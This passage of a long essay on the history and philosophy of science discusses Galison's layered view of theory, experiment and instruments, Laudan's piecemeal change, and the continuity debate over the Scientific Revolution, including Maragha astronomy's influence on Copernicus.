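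Kuhn retreated openly, not quietly as Toulmin had alleged in 1972. He announced in a presidential address that for many years he had been comparing revolutions with the wrong thing. In his later position, changes are small and local, and look gradual to the people who make them. This is closer to Toulmin's position than either of them acknowledged. They would still have disagreed about whether the astronomers who first called the earth a planet did something different in kind from what Galle did when he found Neptune. Kuhn was right that they did, but the astronomers who reclassified Pluto did the same kind of thing as those who first called the earth a planet.

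## Galison on theory, experiment and instruments that change at different times

Kuhn came to see physics as many small communities, each with its own subject and its own revolutions. Peter Galison, an American historian of physics, divided it by type of work instead. He thought theorists, experimenters and instrument makers form separate groups even when they study the same particles, and that each group has its own quiet periods and upheavals. If he is right, a revolution in physics need not change theory, experiment and instruments at the same time.

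### Three pictures of how physics changes

Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, compared his view with two older ones. The logical positivists, philosophers who gathered in Vienna in the 1920s, wanted to build all of science on simple reports of experience. Rudolf Carnap's examples included a report of a pointer at 5, a spark and an explosion, and then a smell of ozone. The positivists thought that scientists replace theories from time to time, but that observations accumulate without a break.

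In the 1950s and 1960s, critics including Kuhn, Feyerabend and N. R. Hanson replied that no observation is free of theory. On Galison's account of their view, observation rests on theory, so a break in theory is also a break in observation.

Galison thought both sides were wrong to assume that one kind of work always supports the other. He proposed three partly independent layers: theory, experiment and instruments. Each layer has breaks, but they usually come at different times, an arrangement he called intercalated. The breaks are staggered like the joints in a brick wall, which would split easily if its joints lined up. The neighbouring bricks hold in Galison's wall, unlike in Toulmin's, where altering a low course brings down everything above it.

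Galison, in *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, explained his difference from the positivists as a reversal of two logical quantifiers. Let *S*(*p*, *c*) mean that a practice *p* survives a change *c*. The positivists believed that one practice, observation, survives every change:

∃*p* ∀*c* *S*(*p*, *c*).

Galison suggested that for every change, some practice or other survives it:

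∀*c* ∃*p* *S*(*p*, *c*).

Physics can keep its continuity even though theory, experiment and instruments each go through abrupt changes, because they change at different times. When quantum mechanics transformed theory in 1926 and 1927, for example, experimenters went on measuring spectra, specific heats and the radiation from hot cavities much as before. Galison expected this, because people testing a strange new theory will use the instruments they trust most.

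Galison's picture of the critics fits only part of what Kuhn wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* describes a Kuhnian paradigm change as one that affects every level, from instruments to goals. But Kuhn wrote in 1962 that most of a scientist's laboratory instruments stay the same through a revolution. He also counted the discovery of X-rays as a revolution, though it did not change theory.

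### Pictures and counts

Galison's main evidence is the history of particle detectors, which he sorted into an image tradition and a logic tradition in *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999). Image detectors make pictures of the paths particles take. In a cloud chamber, moist air expands and cools, and droplets that can be photographed form on the charged atoms a passing particle leaves behind. C. T. R. Wilson, a Scottish physicist, developed the chamber partly to imitate real clouds. Later image detectors used thick photographic emulsions, or a liquid on the point of boiling in which the particle left a trail of bubbles.

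Logic detectors began with the Geiger–Müller counter, which gives an electrical pulse when a particle passes through it but doesn't show where the particle went. Spark chambers and wire chambers developed from it.

Physicists in the two traditions also accepted different kinds of proof. A single clear photograph, or "golden event", could persuade image physicists that a new particle existed. Carl Anderson announced the positron in 1932 largely on the basis of one such photograph. Logic physicists relied on statistics because a single pulse might be an accident. Each tradition trained its own successors. In the image tradition, Robert Millikan taught Anderson to use cloud chambers, and Anderson taught Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber. The traditions finally merged in the time projection chamber, which uses electronic signals to build three-dimensional pictures of large numbers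 of events.

The main changes came in this order:

| Date | Layer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Instruments | Wilson photographs particle tracks |
| 1913 | Theory | Bohr's atom |
| 1925–27 | Theory | Quantum mechanics |
| 1928 | Instruments | Geiger–Müller counter |
| 1947–49 | Theory | Modern quantum electrodynamics |
| 1952 | Instruments | Bubble chamber |
| Mid-1950s | Experiment | Accelerators overtake cosmic rays as the main source of new particles |
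| 1960s | Experiment | Computers take over much of the work of measuring tracks |
| 1964 | Theory | Quarks |
| 1968 | Instruments | Wire chamber |
| 1973 | Theory | Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks |
| 1974 | Instruments | Proposal for the time projection chamber |

The dates alone do not prove that the layers are independent, because every change in theory came within about four years of a change in instruments, though with so many changes in one century, some were bound to fall close together. The causes of the changes are better evidence. Glaser invented the bubble chamber in the hope of saving cosmic-ray physics, which accelerators were making obsolete, and not in response to a new theory of matter. The large hydrogen bubble chambers at Berkeley then depended on cooling equipment from the hydrogen bomb programme.

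Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, had argued that theory and experiment do change together. William McKinney, in a symposium on Galison's *Image and Logic*, quotes Pickering's description of a "self-contained, self-referential package of theoretical and experimental practice". Pickering's example was particle physics in the 1970s, when physicists took up quark theories and also turned from common, glancing collisions to the rare, violent ones that those theories could explain. Theory and experiment seem to have changed together here, but the instruments did not change with them. In November 1974 two groups discovered a particle that convinced many physicists that quarks were real, and one of the groups used spark chambers, a type of detector about fifteen years old.

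Jeff Hughes, a historian of physics, thought that Galison had exaggerated the gap between images and counts. In 1932 Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini put Geiger counters above and below a cloud chamber, so that it took a photograph only when a particle had gone through both counters. Hughes called this a hybrid of the two traditions, half a century before the time projection chamber came into use. He conceded that Blackett and Occhialini may not have used the counters for counting. That concession helps Galison, because they still argued from photographs, but their experiment shows that the two sets of techniques did not stay apart.

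Hughes also complained that Galison had chosen instruments now known to be successful. Blackett's 1924 cloud-chamber photographs of nitrogen nuclei breaking up became famous, but only eight of some 400,000 tracks showed the breakup, and experimenters elsewhere had conflicting results. In *Author's Response*, Galison (1999) answered that he was studying how physicists came to accept certain methods as showing what is real, and had deliberately left out disputes over particular results. This is a fair answer about his purpose, but the choice of instruments still affects the pattern of breaks. A history that included the failures would have more breaks, perhaps in different places.

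### The trading zone

Galison noticed a problem in his own scheme. Theorists and experimenters read different journals, go to different meetings and sometimes disagree about what exists, so by Kuhn's criteria they are separate communities with incommensurable beliefs. In that case, continuity among experimenters can hardly help theorists through a revolution, and Galison feared that his layers would separate "like decaying plywood".

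Galison found a solution in anthropology. In the Cauca Valley in Colombia, some peasants believed that a banknote hidden in a godparent's hand during a baptism would receive the blessing instead of the child. They thought the owner could then spend the note and it would come back with others from the till. Shopkeepers had no such beliefs about money, but they could still sell these peasants eggs, because the two sides only had to agree on the price. Galison used the term "trading zone" for a place where groups coordinate in this limited way.

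Physicists did something similar when they measured the mass of fast electrons in the early 1900s. Max Abraham thought that an electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Lorentz agreed about the field but thought that the sphere flattened as it moved. Einstein started from the measurement of space and time and assumed nothing about the electron's structure. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories both implied that an electron moving at speed *v* has a mass, as measured by a sideways force, of

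*m* = *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *m*₀ is its mass at low speeds. At four-fifths of the speed of light this is about 1.67*m*₀, while Abraham's formula gives about 1.47*m*₀.

Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer tested these predictions by deflecting electrons with electric and magnetic fields. When Kaufmann's results favoured Abraham, Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of [his] Latin". Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but not that it was relevant. Bucherer's 1908 results favoured Lorentz and Einstein.

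Feyerabend had said that in such cases there is really a separate experiment for each theory. He thought that scientists who deny this are mistaken, care only about formulas, or switch between theories too fast to notice. Galison found no sign in the published or unpublished papers that Einstein or Lorentz ever switched to the other's way of calculating. This is good evidence against Feyerabend, but not against Kuhn's position of 1969, since by then Kuhn accepted that scientists can compare theories whose concepts differ. The trade was also limited, because Lorentz and Einstein predicted the same mass, so no measurement of it could tell physicists whether there was an ether.

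Galison also described a trading zone that may have changed a theory. In 1940 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up a laboratory to develop radar. Its physicists knew Maxwell's equations, but these were too complicated to solve for every part of a radar set. Its engineers had simple rules for circuits, but the rules failed for microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of the components. The theorist Julian Schwinger learned to treat a complicated junction as a black box, replacing it in his calculations with an imaginary circuit that gave the same output for any input.

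In 1947 Schwinger used a similar strategy in quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons. Calculations there involved processes at extremely high energies that nobody understood. He absorbed their effects into a few quantities that experimenters could measure, a procedure called renormalization. Schwinger later traced the idea to his work on radar. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who developed an equivalent method in Japan, had worked on a similar radar problem during the war. But Richard Feynman, who had spent the war working on the atomic bomb, found another equivalent method, so radar work can't have been essential.

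Kuhn thought that people who want to understand an unfamiliar theory must learn its language, as bilinguals do. Galison thought that traders could manage with much less, and he compared their shared terms and techniques to a pidgin, a simplified language that two peoples use for trade. For example, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote two textbooks of quantum field theory in the 1960s. The first, written for experimenters among others, gave rules for calculation without most of the proofs. Its basic mathematical object stood for the wave of a single particle. In the second, written for theorists, the same object stood for something that creates and destroys particles at every point in space. Readers of either book could calculate how an electron deflects light and get the same answer. Hughes found the comparison with pidgins overstretched, though he thought the trading zone was a very useful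 idea.

Galison concluded that physics is stable because it is disunified. If all of physics rested on one theory, physicists would have nothing left if that theory failed. Separate groups also have separate reasons for their beliefs. Experimenters trust an effect if it persists when they change the sample or the temperature, while theorists trust an object such as a black hole if they cannot remove it without damaging other parts of their theory. A conclusion is better supported when both groups reach it, just as a story is more credible when two witnesses tell it without having talked to each other. The groups must therefore be independent, but in close enough contact to know that they are discussing the same thing. Galison does not say how much contact would undermine their independence.

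Alan Chalmers, a philosopher of science, doubted that trade could explain how particle physics as a whole makes progress, because trading partners need not have a common aim. And if each layer improves against the background of the others, there could be as many sorts of progress as there are sorts of change. Galison partly agreed, since accelerator builders measure progress by the energy of their beams and theorists by how many forces they have unified. But he argued that coordination between groups lets physicists tell a common history, as when Kaufmann's data allowed theorists to compare their theories. He added that such a history cannot extend back indefinitely. Medieval mechanics shares some meanings with Galileo's, and Galileo's with that of the nineteenth century, but medieval and nineteenth-century mechanics may have nothing important in common.

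### Laudan's theories, methods and aims

The American philosopher Larry Laudan had already argued that scientists replace their commitments one at a time. Laudan, in *Science and Values* (1984), distinguished a science's theories (*T*), its methods for judging them (*M*) and its aims (*A*). He took Kuhn to mean that all three change in one step. Scientists could then give no neutral reason for the change, because the old methods and aims would favour the old theory, and the new ones the new theory. Laudan thought that the usual sequence was more like

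(*T*₁, *M*₁, *A*₁) → (*T*₂, *M*₁, *A*₁) → (*T*₂, *M*₂, *A*₁) → (*T*₂, *M*₂, *A*₂).

Two of the three commitments stay fixed at each step, and scientists can use them to justify changing the third. A historian who compares only the beginning with the end will see a total change, although nobody experienced one.

One of Laudan's cases was eighteenth-century physics. Many of Newton's followers said scientists should accept only what they could infer from observation. But some of their most successful theories, such as Franklin's theory of electricity, used invisible fluids. David Hartley and Georges-Louis Le Sage, who had proposed invisible mechanisms of their own, argued that scientists could legitimately guess at such things and test the consequences. This method became widely accepted only in the nineteenth century, long after scientists had begun using theories that needed it.

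The case supports Laudan, but not at every step. Critics rejected Le Sage's theory of gravity because they disapproved of guessing at invisible particles. To accept the theory, they would have had to change their method at the same time. Laudan's sequence works only if enough people find the new theory convincing by the old standards, as they did with Franklin's.

It is easier to believe that a revolution happened in small steps if it was slow. The Copernican revolution, McMullin's example of a change in standards, took almost a century and a half by his dating. Martinez, in *Analysis of the Prevailing Views Regarding the Nature of Theory-Change*, objects that past examples can't guarantee that future revolutions will also be piecemeal. That is true, but Laudan didn't need a guarantee, because Kuhn had made a general claim about how mature sciences change, and a few good counterexamples are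 enough to refute it.

### Sharp breaks within a layer

Galison and Laudan make a strong case against the claim that a revolution changes everything at once, but neither shows that the changes are gradual. Quantum mechanics was an abrupt change for theorists, even if it changed little for the people measuring spectra, and in Laudan's account the step from one theory to the next could be as abrupt as any that Kuhn described. Kuhn's later position could also allow for breaks at different times, since he could ask for whom a change was revolutionary. Galison points out that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers each count as a separate scientific community by Kuhn's own tests. Kuhn would then have to give up the idea that one paradigm unites all three, but each group could still alternate between normal work and revolution.

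Computer simulation may be a break that people recognised at the time. In the Monte Carlo method, a computer uses random numbers to imitate, for instance, particles passing through a detector. David Gooding, another of the reviewers, doubted that this was profoundly new, because scientists had been doing thought experiments since the seventeenth century. Galison replied that physicists had seen it as a break when it happened and had argued over whether it was theory or experiment. He added that a simulation, unlike a thought experiment, comes out differently on each run, and that neither theorists nor experimenters accepted the people who specialised in simulation.

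Such impressions are not always reliable. Physicists in every generation felt that large teams were destroying an older, more personal kind of research. Luis Alvarez's competitors at Berkeley thought so when his group had thirty members. Physicists who later worked in collaborations of 2,500 thought a group of thirty seemed cosy.

Breaks in different layers sometimes coincide. By Hughes's account, nuclear physicists changed almost everything between about 1928 and 1932. A controversy between laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna had discredited the old method of counting particles by watching for flashes on a screen, and electronic counters replaced it. Experimenters such as Ernest Rutherford accepted quantum mechanics, and physicists began to use accelerators. Galison allows for this, saying that historians must find out in each case whether the breaks coincide. But then his scheme is compatible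 with any pattern, and only a count of many cases could show that breaks usually come at different times.

It is also uncertain how far the scheme applies before the twentieth century, because the same people often worked on theory, experiments and instruments. Chalmers raised this question, and Galison answered that the layers exist wherever the practices have some independence, even within one person. Lavoisier is a mixed case. He collected gases in much the same way as Priestley, so some techniques survived the change of theory. But he also commissioned elaborate new instruments to show that water is a compound of two gases, and Priestley refused to trust results that required such large and expensive apparatus.

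## Continuity and rupture in histories of the Scientific Revolution

The scientific revolution that most people think of first is the period from about 1500 to 1700, when Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton worked. By the end, most European astronomers believed that the earth moves and that the same laws hold on earth and in the heavens, which hardly anyone had believed at the start. Historians accept this, but for more than a century they have disagreed about whether there was a break with earlier science. Defenders of the continuity thesis think that early modern science grew steadily out of medieval and Islamic work.

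### Duhem and the masters of Paris

Duhem, who traced the inverse square law back to Aristotle, was the first to argue for continuity in detail. As late as 1903 he thought the Middle Ages had contributed nothing to science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he changed his mind in 1904, when he was writing a history of statics and came across a reference to an unknown medieval author, Jordanus de Nemore. His search for Jordanus led him to other forgotten authors, and eventually to a group of fourteenth-century scholars at the University of Paris. He concluded that Galileo was their heir.

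Duhem set out the case briefly in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *History of Physics* (1911). Aristotle had taught that the air pushes a thrown stone along. Jean Buridan, who became rector of the university in 1327, attributed the motion instead to the impetus that the stone gets from the thrower, which lasts until weight and air resistance destroy it. Impetus depends on the quantity of matter *m* and the speed *v*:

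impetus ∝ *mv*.

Duhem saw the first form of the law of inertia, and a single mechanics for heaven and earth, in the argument that God could have set the celestial spheres turning at the creation and then left them alone. On this argument, nothing in the heavens resists motion, so the spheres would keep turning forever, like a perfectly balanced millstone.

Buridan's impetus does resemble later concepts in mechanics, but Duhem exaggerated the resemblance. He said that impetus plays exactly the role of both Descartes's quantity of motion and Leibniz's *vis viva*. It cannot play both roles, because quantity of motion is *mv* and *vis viva* is *mv*². Leibniz introduced his measure because he thought Descartes's was wrong. Impetus is also a cause that keeps a body moving, whereas in Newton's mechanics steady motion in a straight line needs no cause.

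Duhem was similarly generous to Albert of Saxony, another of the Paris masters, who said that the speed of a falling body grows in proportion either to the time elapsed or to the distance fallen. The first option leads to Galileo's law, in which the distance fallen is proportional to the square of the time. The second, *v* = *ks*, implies

*s* = *s*₀e^(*kt*),

so a body that has not yet fallen any distance (*s*₀ = 0) never starts. Galileo himself accepted the second option in 1604 and later gave it up. The right answer was available in the fourteenth century, but only as one of two possibilities.

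Duhem also gave the Church an important part. In 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned the opinion that God could not move the whole universe in a straight line because that would leave a vacuum behind. Duhem thought this had freed scholars to consider things that Aristotle had called impossible, and wrote that if he had to date the birth of modern science, he would choose 1277.

Duhem believed in continuity, yet he gave modern science a date of birth, so he moved the break at least as much as he denied it. Stoffel (2017), in *L'« Histoire de la physique » de Pierre Duhem*, shows that Duhem later preferred the date of Buridan's theory of impetus, and that from 1893 onwards he used the word "revolution" in more than fifteen contexts. He applied it to Copernicus, to Lavoisier and to the century after 1277, and he thought Kepler's abandonment of circular orbits was an even deeper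 revolution than Copernicus's. Stoffel concludes that Duhem denied only that revolutions come from nothing.

### Medieval methods and foundations

The historian A. C. Crombie looked for continuity in method rather than in doctrine. In a 1953 book on Robert Grosseteste, a thirteenth-century Oxford scholar, he argued that Grosseteste and his followers worked out the main features of experimental science. They analysed a phenomenon into its possible causes, deduced what each cause would produce, and used experience to rule out the false causes.

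The study of the rainbow is an example of both continuity and rupture. In about 1300 Thierry of Freiberg used water-filled glass balls to imitate raindrops, and showed that light reflects inside each drop. Descartes used the same technique more than three hundred years later, in the 1630s, but he also knew the sine law of refraction. He used it in a new calculation, which showed that the rays leaving a drop crowd together at about 42 degrees. This explains the size of the bow.

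Edward Grant, an American historian, made a more cautious claim in *The Foundations of Modern Science in the Middle Ages* (1996). He argued that the Scientific Revolution required Latin translations of Greek and Arabic works, universities that taught them, theologians who tolerated secular learning, and a long tradition of argument about Aristotle. This is easier to defend than Duhem's thesis, but it doesn't exclude a sudden change, because a revolution that depended on these conditions could still have happened quickly.

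The historian Alexandre Koyré discussed Crombie's book in *The Origins of Modern Science* (1956). He credited Duhem with revealing medieval science, but he did not think that rules of method had produced the new physics. He thought the decisive change was in people's idea of what nature is. Aristotle's followers believed in a finite universe where each kind of body had its natural place. Galileo and his successors thought of bodies as moving in a geometrical space where all places are alike. In such a space, unlike in Aristotle's universe, a body can move in a straight line forever.

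The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield thought that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity". Jardine (2003) was puzzled by this enthusiasm, because Butterfield had attacked "Whig" history, which judges the past by the present. But Butterfield was measuring the revolution's importance, which can reasonably be judged by its later effects, although those effects do not show how quickly it happened. He knew Duhem's evidence well, and began his 1949 book with a chapter on impetus. He also described the revolution in chemistry as "postponed" until the late eighteenth century, so even he did not think that all the sciences had changed together.

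Koyré warned against making too much of continuity. Stoffel quotes him as saying that there are no leaps between the seed and the tree, and that the continuity of the spectrum does not make its colours less different. Stoffel thinks that Duhem and Koyré would have agreed about this, and that their histories complement each other. This is true up to a point, but Koyré rejected Duhem's view that the main ideas of modern science existed by 1377.

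### The Tusi couple

Duhem's history of continuity left out the Islamic world almost entirely. "There is no Arabian science", he wrote, and he claimed that Muslim astronomers had added nothing essential to the theory of the planets. He was wrong, since Copernicus's planetary models use mathematical devices that Muslim astronomers had developed earlier.

In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. To match the observations, Ptolemy had the epicycle's centre move at a speed that looks steady from the equant, a point that is neither the earth nor the centre of the larger circle. This broke the rule that heavenly motions must be uniform about their own centres. In the thirteenth century, astronomers connected with the observatory at Maragha in north-western Iran tried to remove the equant while keeping the model's predictions.

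Nasir al-Din al-Tusi did it with two circles. A small circle of radius *r* rolls inside a circle of radius 2*r*. The centre of the small circle goes round in one direction while the small circle itself turns at the same rate in the other. A point on its rim then has the coordinates

*x* = *r* cos *t* + *r* cos *t* = 2*r* cos *t*,  *y* = *r* sin *t* − *r* sin *t* = 0,

so it moves back and forth along a straight line. With this device, the Tusi couple, an astronomer can bring an epicycle nearer to the earth and take it away again using only uniform rotations. *Astronomy in the Islamic World* (2026) describes the couple as shattering the Aristotelian view that only circular motions occur in the heavens. But every part of the device turns in a circle, and al-Tusi's purpose was to obey the rule of uniform rotation better than Ptolemy had.

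Ibn al-Shatir, the fourteenth-century timekeeper of the great mosque in Damascus, replaced the equant with additional small epicycles. In 1957 Victor Roberts pointed out that Ibn al-Shatir's model of the moon was the same as Copernicus's, and historians soon found other matches. Erwan Penchèvre lists several in his edition of Ibn al-Shatir's book, *Ibn al-Šāṭir, L'achèvement de l'enquête et la correction des fondements* (2017). In Copernicus's early sketch of his system, the *Commentariolus*, the models of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are Ibn al-Shatir's with the origin moved. In *De revolutionibus* (1543), the models of these three planets are identical to those of al-Urdi, another Maragha astronomer. Copernicus's models of Mercury and Venus are easy adaptations of Ibn al-Shatir's. Copernicus also used the Tusi couple.

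### Whether Copernicus knew his predecessors

The number of matches suggests that Copernicus had learned of these models, but nobody has found a Latin translation that he could have read. *The Persian-Toledan Astronomical Connection and the European Renaissance* (2007) reports a growing consensus that he heard of the couple, probably through Byzantine intermediaries, but states that the exact route is unknown. A Greek manuscript now in the Vatican contains a diagram of the couple. Giovanni Battista Amico, who like Copernicus had studied at Padua, published a version of the couple in 1536.

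*A rebuttal of recent arguments for Maragha influence on Copernicus* (Blåsjö, 2018) disputes the evidence piece by piece. In the manuscript of *De revolutionibus*, soon after describing the couple, Copernicus wrote that "some people call this" motion along the width of a circle. Several historians read the remark as an admission that others had used the device. Blåsjö thinks "this" means only the back-and-forth motion, *x* = 2*r* cos *t*, which anyone can get by projecting a point moving around a circle onto its diameter. He is probably right, because Copernicus went on to describe how people measure the motion, not how they produce it.

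Another argument relies on the close match between the letters in al-Tusi's and Copernicus's diagrams. Blåsjö answers that Copernicus labelled the points alphabetically in the order in which his proof mentions them, as Euclid did. He also asks why Copernicus, who cited obscure Greeks in support of his ideas, cited Islamic astronomers only for their observations. The citations are weaker evidence, since Copernicus crossed out a passage that named Aristarchus as a believer in the earth's motion.

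The number of matches is harder to explain away, but the matches are not independent of one another. A well-known fault of Ptolemy's theory of the moon is that it sometimes brings the moon so close that it should look almost twice its usual width. The mechanism that causes this is similar to the one he used for Mercury. In his *Reply to Arun Bala on Copernicus-Maragha issue*, Blåsjö argues that someone who removed this mechanism from one model would naturally remove it from the other. Sajjad Nikfahm-Khubravan and Jamil Ragep objected in 2019 that such appeals to what is natural lack historical evidence. In *Reply to Nikfahm-Khubravan & Ragep on Copernicus*, Blåsjö answered that the opposite claim lacks it too.

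Whether Copernicus borrowed the models or reinvented them is still an open question. In 2023 Blåsjö himself described influence as the common view, while *Astronomy in the Islamic World* says that Copernicus probably reinvented the couple. The dispute about a break does not depend on the answer, because in either case the geometry was not the revolutionary part of his astronomy. If he borrowed the models, his geometry came from the Maragha tradition. If he reinvented them, he was working on Ptolemy's faults by the same standards as Ibn al-Shatir and reaching the same results.

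### What Copernicus added

The change of origin was new. In Ptolemy's theory, two arrows added together give the position of an outer planet as seen from the earth:

**p** = **d** + **e**,

where **d** runs from the earth to the centre of the epicycle and **e** from there to the planet. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn alike, **e** always points in the same direction as the line from the earth to the sun. Ptolemy had no explanation for this. Copernicus took **e** to be the line from the earth to the sun, and **d** to be the line from the sun to the planet. The sum stays the same, and so do the predicted directions.

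However, **e** must now have the same length for every planet. Ptolemy's theory had fixed only the ratio of **d** to **e** for each planet separately. In that theory, if **d** is 60 units long, **e** is 39.5 for Mars, 11.5 for Jupiter and 6.5 for Saturn. On Copernicus's interpretation, these planets are therefore about 60/39.5 = 1.5, 60/11.5 = 5.2 and 60/6.5 = 9.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is. The modern figures are 1.5, 5.2 and 9.5. Neither Ptolemy nor Ibn al-Shatir could have obtained these distances from the observed motions alone, because each treated the epicycles as separate mechanisms.

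In Kuhn's terms, Copernicus did both normal and revolutionary science in one book. Removing the equant was a puzzle within Ptolemy's astronomy that astronomers had been trying to solve for three centuries. His claim that the earth moves contradicted that astronomy and required a new meaning for "planet". This example supports Kuhn's claim that the two kinds of work differ, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that they belong to separate periods.

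Some of Copernicus's first readers did not notice which part of his work was revolutionary. Erasmus Reinhold, a professor at Wittenberg who calculated new planetary tables from *De revolutionibus*, wrote on the title page of his copy that celestial motion is uniform and circular, or composed of uniform and circular motions. He admired Copernicus for eliminating the equant and showed little interest in the moving earth.

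### Arguing from precursors

A historian who finds a precursor for each part of Copernicus's theory may conclude that the theory as a whole was nothing new. This inference is invalid. Let *C*(*T*, *p*) mean that an earlier theory *T* contains the part *p*. Then

∀*p* ∃*T* *C*(*T*, *p*) does not imply ∃*T* ∀*p* *C*(*T*, *p*).

Ibn al-Shatir had the geometry that Copernicus used and Aristarchus had the moving earth, but as far as anyone knows nobody before Copernicus had both. So the fact that every idea had some precursor doesn't mean that some precursor had every idea. Galison's argument also reverses the order of "every" and "some".

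Some thinkers also look like precursors only in hindsight. In his 1911 article, Duhem noted that John Scotus Eriugena, a ninth-century philosopher, had described Mercury, Venus, Mars and Jupiter as going round the sun. Had Eriugena added Saturn, Duhem wrote, he would have deserved the title of precursor of Tycho Brahe. But neither Eriugena nor his contemporaries could have seen his remark as an unfinished version of Tycho's system, because that requires already knowing Tycho's system.

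Duhem had a better case for Buridan, because he looked for evidence that Buridan's ideas had reached Galileo. He pointed out that Galileo referred to the "Doctores Parisienses", and that printers had published Albert of Saxony's works repeatedly in the sixteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crombie, Adriano Carugo and William Wallace later clarified how the ideas reached him. Galileo did inherit something from Paris, but this evidence does not show how much he changed it.

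### Shapin and Wootton

By the 1990s many historians doubted that there had been a single event to explain. Shapin began his short book *The Scientific Revolution* (1996) by saying that there was "no such thing". He described instead "a diverse array of cultural practices" for understanding and controlling nature, in a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Scientific Revolution*. The people involved disagreed about how to do this. Galileo, for example, thought that nature was mathematical, while the English chemist Robert Boyle kept mathematics out of most of his experimental reports.

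Yee (1997), in *The Scientific Revolution*, learned from Shapin that probably nobody had used the phrase "the Scientific Revolution" before 1939. The idea is older, since Duhem wrote in 1893 that one of the greatest revolutions in thought took place around 1600.

Shapin's argument counts against the claim that everything changed together, but it doesn't show that the changes were small. The Industrial Revolution was also a collection of different changes, in cotton, iron and steam, and it still changed people's lives enormously.

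The British historian David Wootton defended a real break in *The Invention of Science* (2015). As Friends of Darwin's *Book review* quotes him, modern science "was invented between 1572", when Tycho saw a new star, and 1704, when Newton published his *Opticks*. The moon is about sixty earth radii away, so as the earth's rotation (or the sky's) changes an observer's viewpoint, the moon shifts against the stars by up to about

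1/60 radian ≈ 1°.

Tycho could measure much smaller angles, and he found no such shift in the new star. It was therefore far beyond the moon, where Aristotle's followers believed nothing ever changes. According to Science News' *Historian puts new spin on scientific revolution*, Wootton thinks the star signaled the revolution but did not cause it.

Much of Wootton's evidence is linguistic. He argues that in this period people acquired the vocabulary scientists still use, including "facts", "experiments", "hypotheses", "theories" and "evidence" in their modern senses. He connects the change with the voyages of exploration, which had shown that there were things to discover that the ancients had not known. A general change in vocabulary is better evidence of a break than a list of great books, because it reflects the habits of many people. Wootton's evidence resembles Kuhn's later criterion,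 although these are words for doing science rather than for sorting things into kinds.

The usual objection, that every discovery builds on earlier ones, is true but would rule out every other revolution as well as the Scientific Revolution. A better objection is that people can do something before they have a word for it. Thierry of Freiberg tested an explanation with glass balls about three centuries before "experiment" took on its modern meaning. A new word may therefore show when an activity became common and respectable, but not when it began. Wootton can accept this, since a practice changes a community by spreading through it, which can happen well after someone first tries it.

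### How the scale affects the answer

A longer time scale can make a sudden change look gradual or a slow one look sudden. The Scientific Revolution, as Wootton dates it, took 132 years, or five generations. That is about a fifteenth of the time between Aristotle and Newton, so on a chart of the whole period it looks like a step. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, in his chapter *The Origins of Modern Science*, remarked that progress may look uniform when mapped on a large enough scale, but also that new epochs emerge with "comparative suddenness" against the tens of thousands of years of human history.

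In the invented example of conceptual links, small changes added up to a revolution over fourteen generations, which is about the length of the 350 years from Buridan to Newton's *Principia*. But Duhem's own chronology is uneven. He described a century of rapid progress at Paris, which war and the schism in the Church suddenly stopped, and a period in which the Paris doctrines spread abroad before Copernicus and Galileo used them. Such a list of landmarks is only a rough guide to the pace of change, since it depends on which periods historians have studied. Before 1904 they had hardly studied the fourteenth century, so it seemed to have no landmarks.

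The claim that everything changes together in a scientific revolution depends heavily on the time scale. Over several centuries, astronomy and mechanics changed together, but the individual changes were decades apart. Copernicus set the earth in motion in 1543 but kept the circles, Kepler gave up the circles in 1609, and a mechanics that could explain the result came only in 1687. The claim that normal and revolutionary science occupy separate periods also depends on scale, because the fourteen centuries of Ptolemaic astronomy look quiet only if the arguments at Maragha are left out.

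Evidence of gradual change does less to undermine the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind. However slowly people came to believe that a moving body needs no cause to keep it moving, that belief contradicts Buridan's view that it does. A community's opinion can change gradually through many individual changes of mind, each a clean break with what that person thought before.

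Whether people at the time saw a revolution varied with the person and the date. Reinhold apparently saw none in *De revolutionibus* in the 1540s. By 1609 Kepler was calling his book on Mars a *New Astronomy*, and in 1638 Galileo published his *Two New Sciences*. "New" was fashionable in seventeenth-century book titles, including those of many books now forgotten, so the word alone is weak evidence that an author saw a revolution. But Kepler explained in his book that he was giving up circular orbits, which astronomers had accepted for two thousand years, and he knew how much he was asking of his readers.

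## What case studies and publication data show

Most arguments about Kuhn's distinction rest on a few famous episodes, such as the work of Copernicus, Lavoisier and Einstein. L. Pearce Williams thought this was far too little evidence, and wrote in *Normal Science, Scientific Revolutions and the History of Science* (1970) that the history of science "cannot bear such a load at this time".

Williams saw two respectable ways to find out what scientists normally do. Sociologists could study them directly, but they would have to decide whose opinion counted, such as whether someone who accurately measures nuclear cross-sections should count as much as Peter Debye, who had won a Nobel Prize. Historians could study the records, but published papers can hide what a scientist was trying to do, as Faraday's did. Williams asked for "a lot more examples". Historians and philosophers collected some in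 the 1980s, and more recently researchers have used citation databases to compare millions of papers.

### Testing theses on historical cases

In *Scientific Change*, Laudan and colleagues (1986) broke the theories of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and others into a long list of theses. They replaced "paradigm", "research programme" and similar terms with the neutral phrase "guiding assumptions", so that historians could test rival theories on the same case. Several of the theses concern the sharp divide.

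| Question | Thesis attributed to Kuhn | Opposing thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Scientists introduce new guiding assumptions only when the old ones are already in question | Scientists seriously explore new assumptions long before these overcome the old ones (Feyerabend, Laudan) |
| Rivals | Competition between sets of assumptions is the exception | Competition is the rule (Lakatos, Laudan, Feyerabend) |
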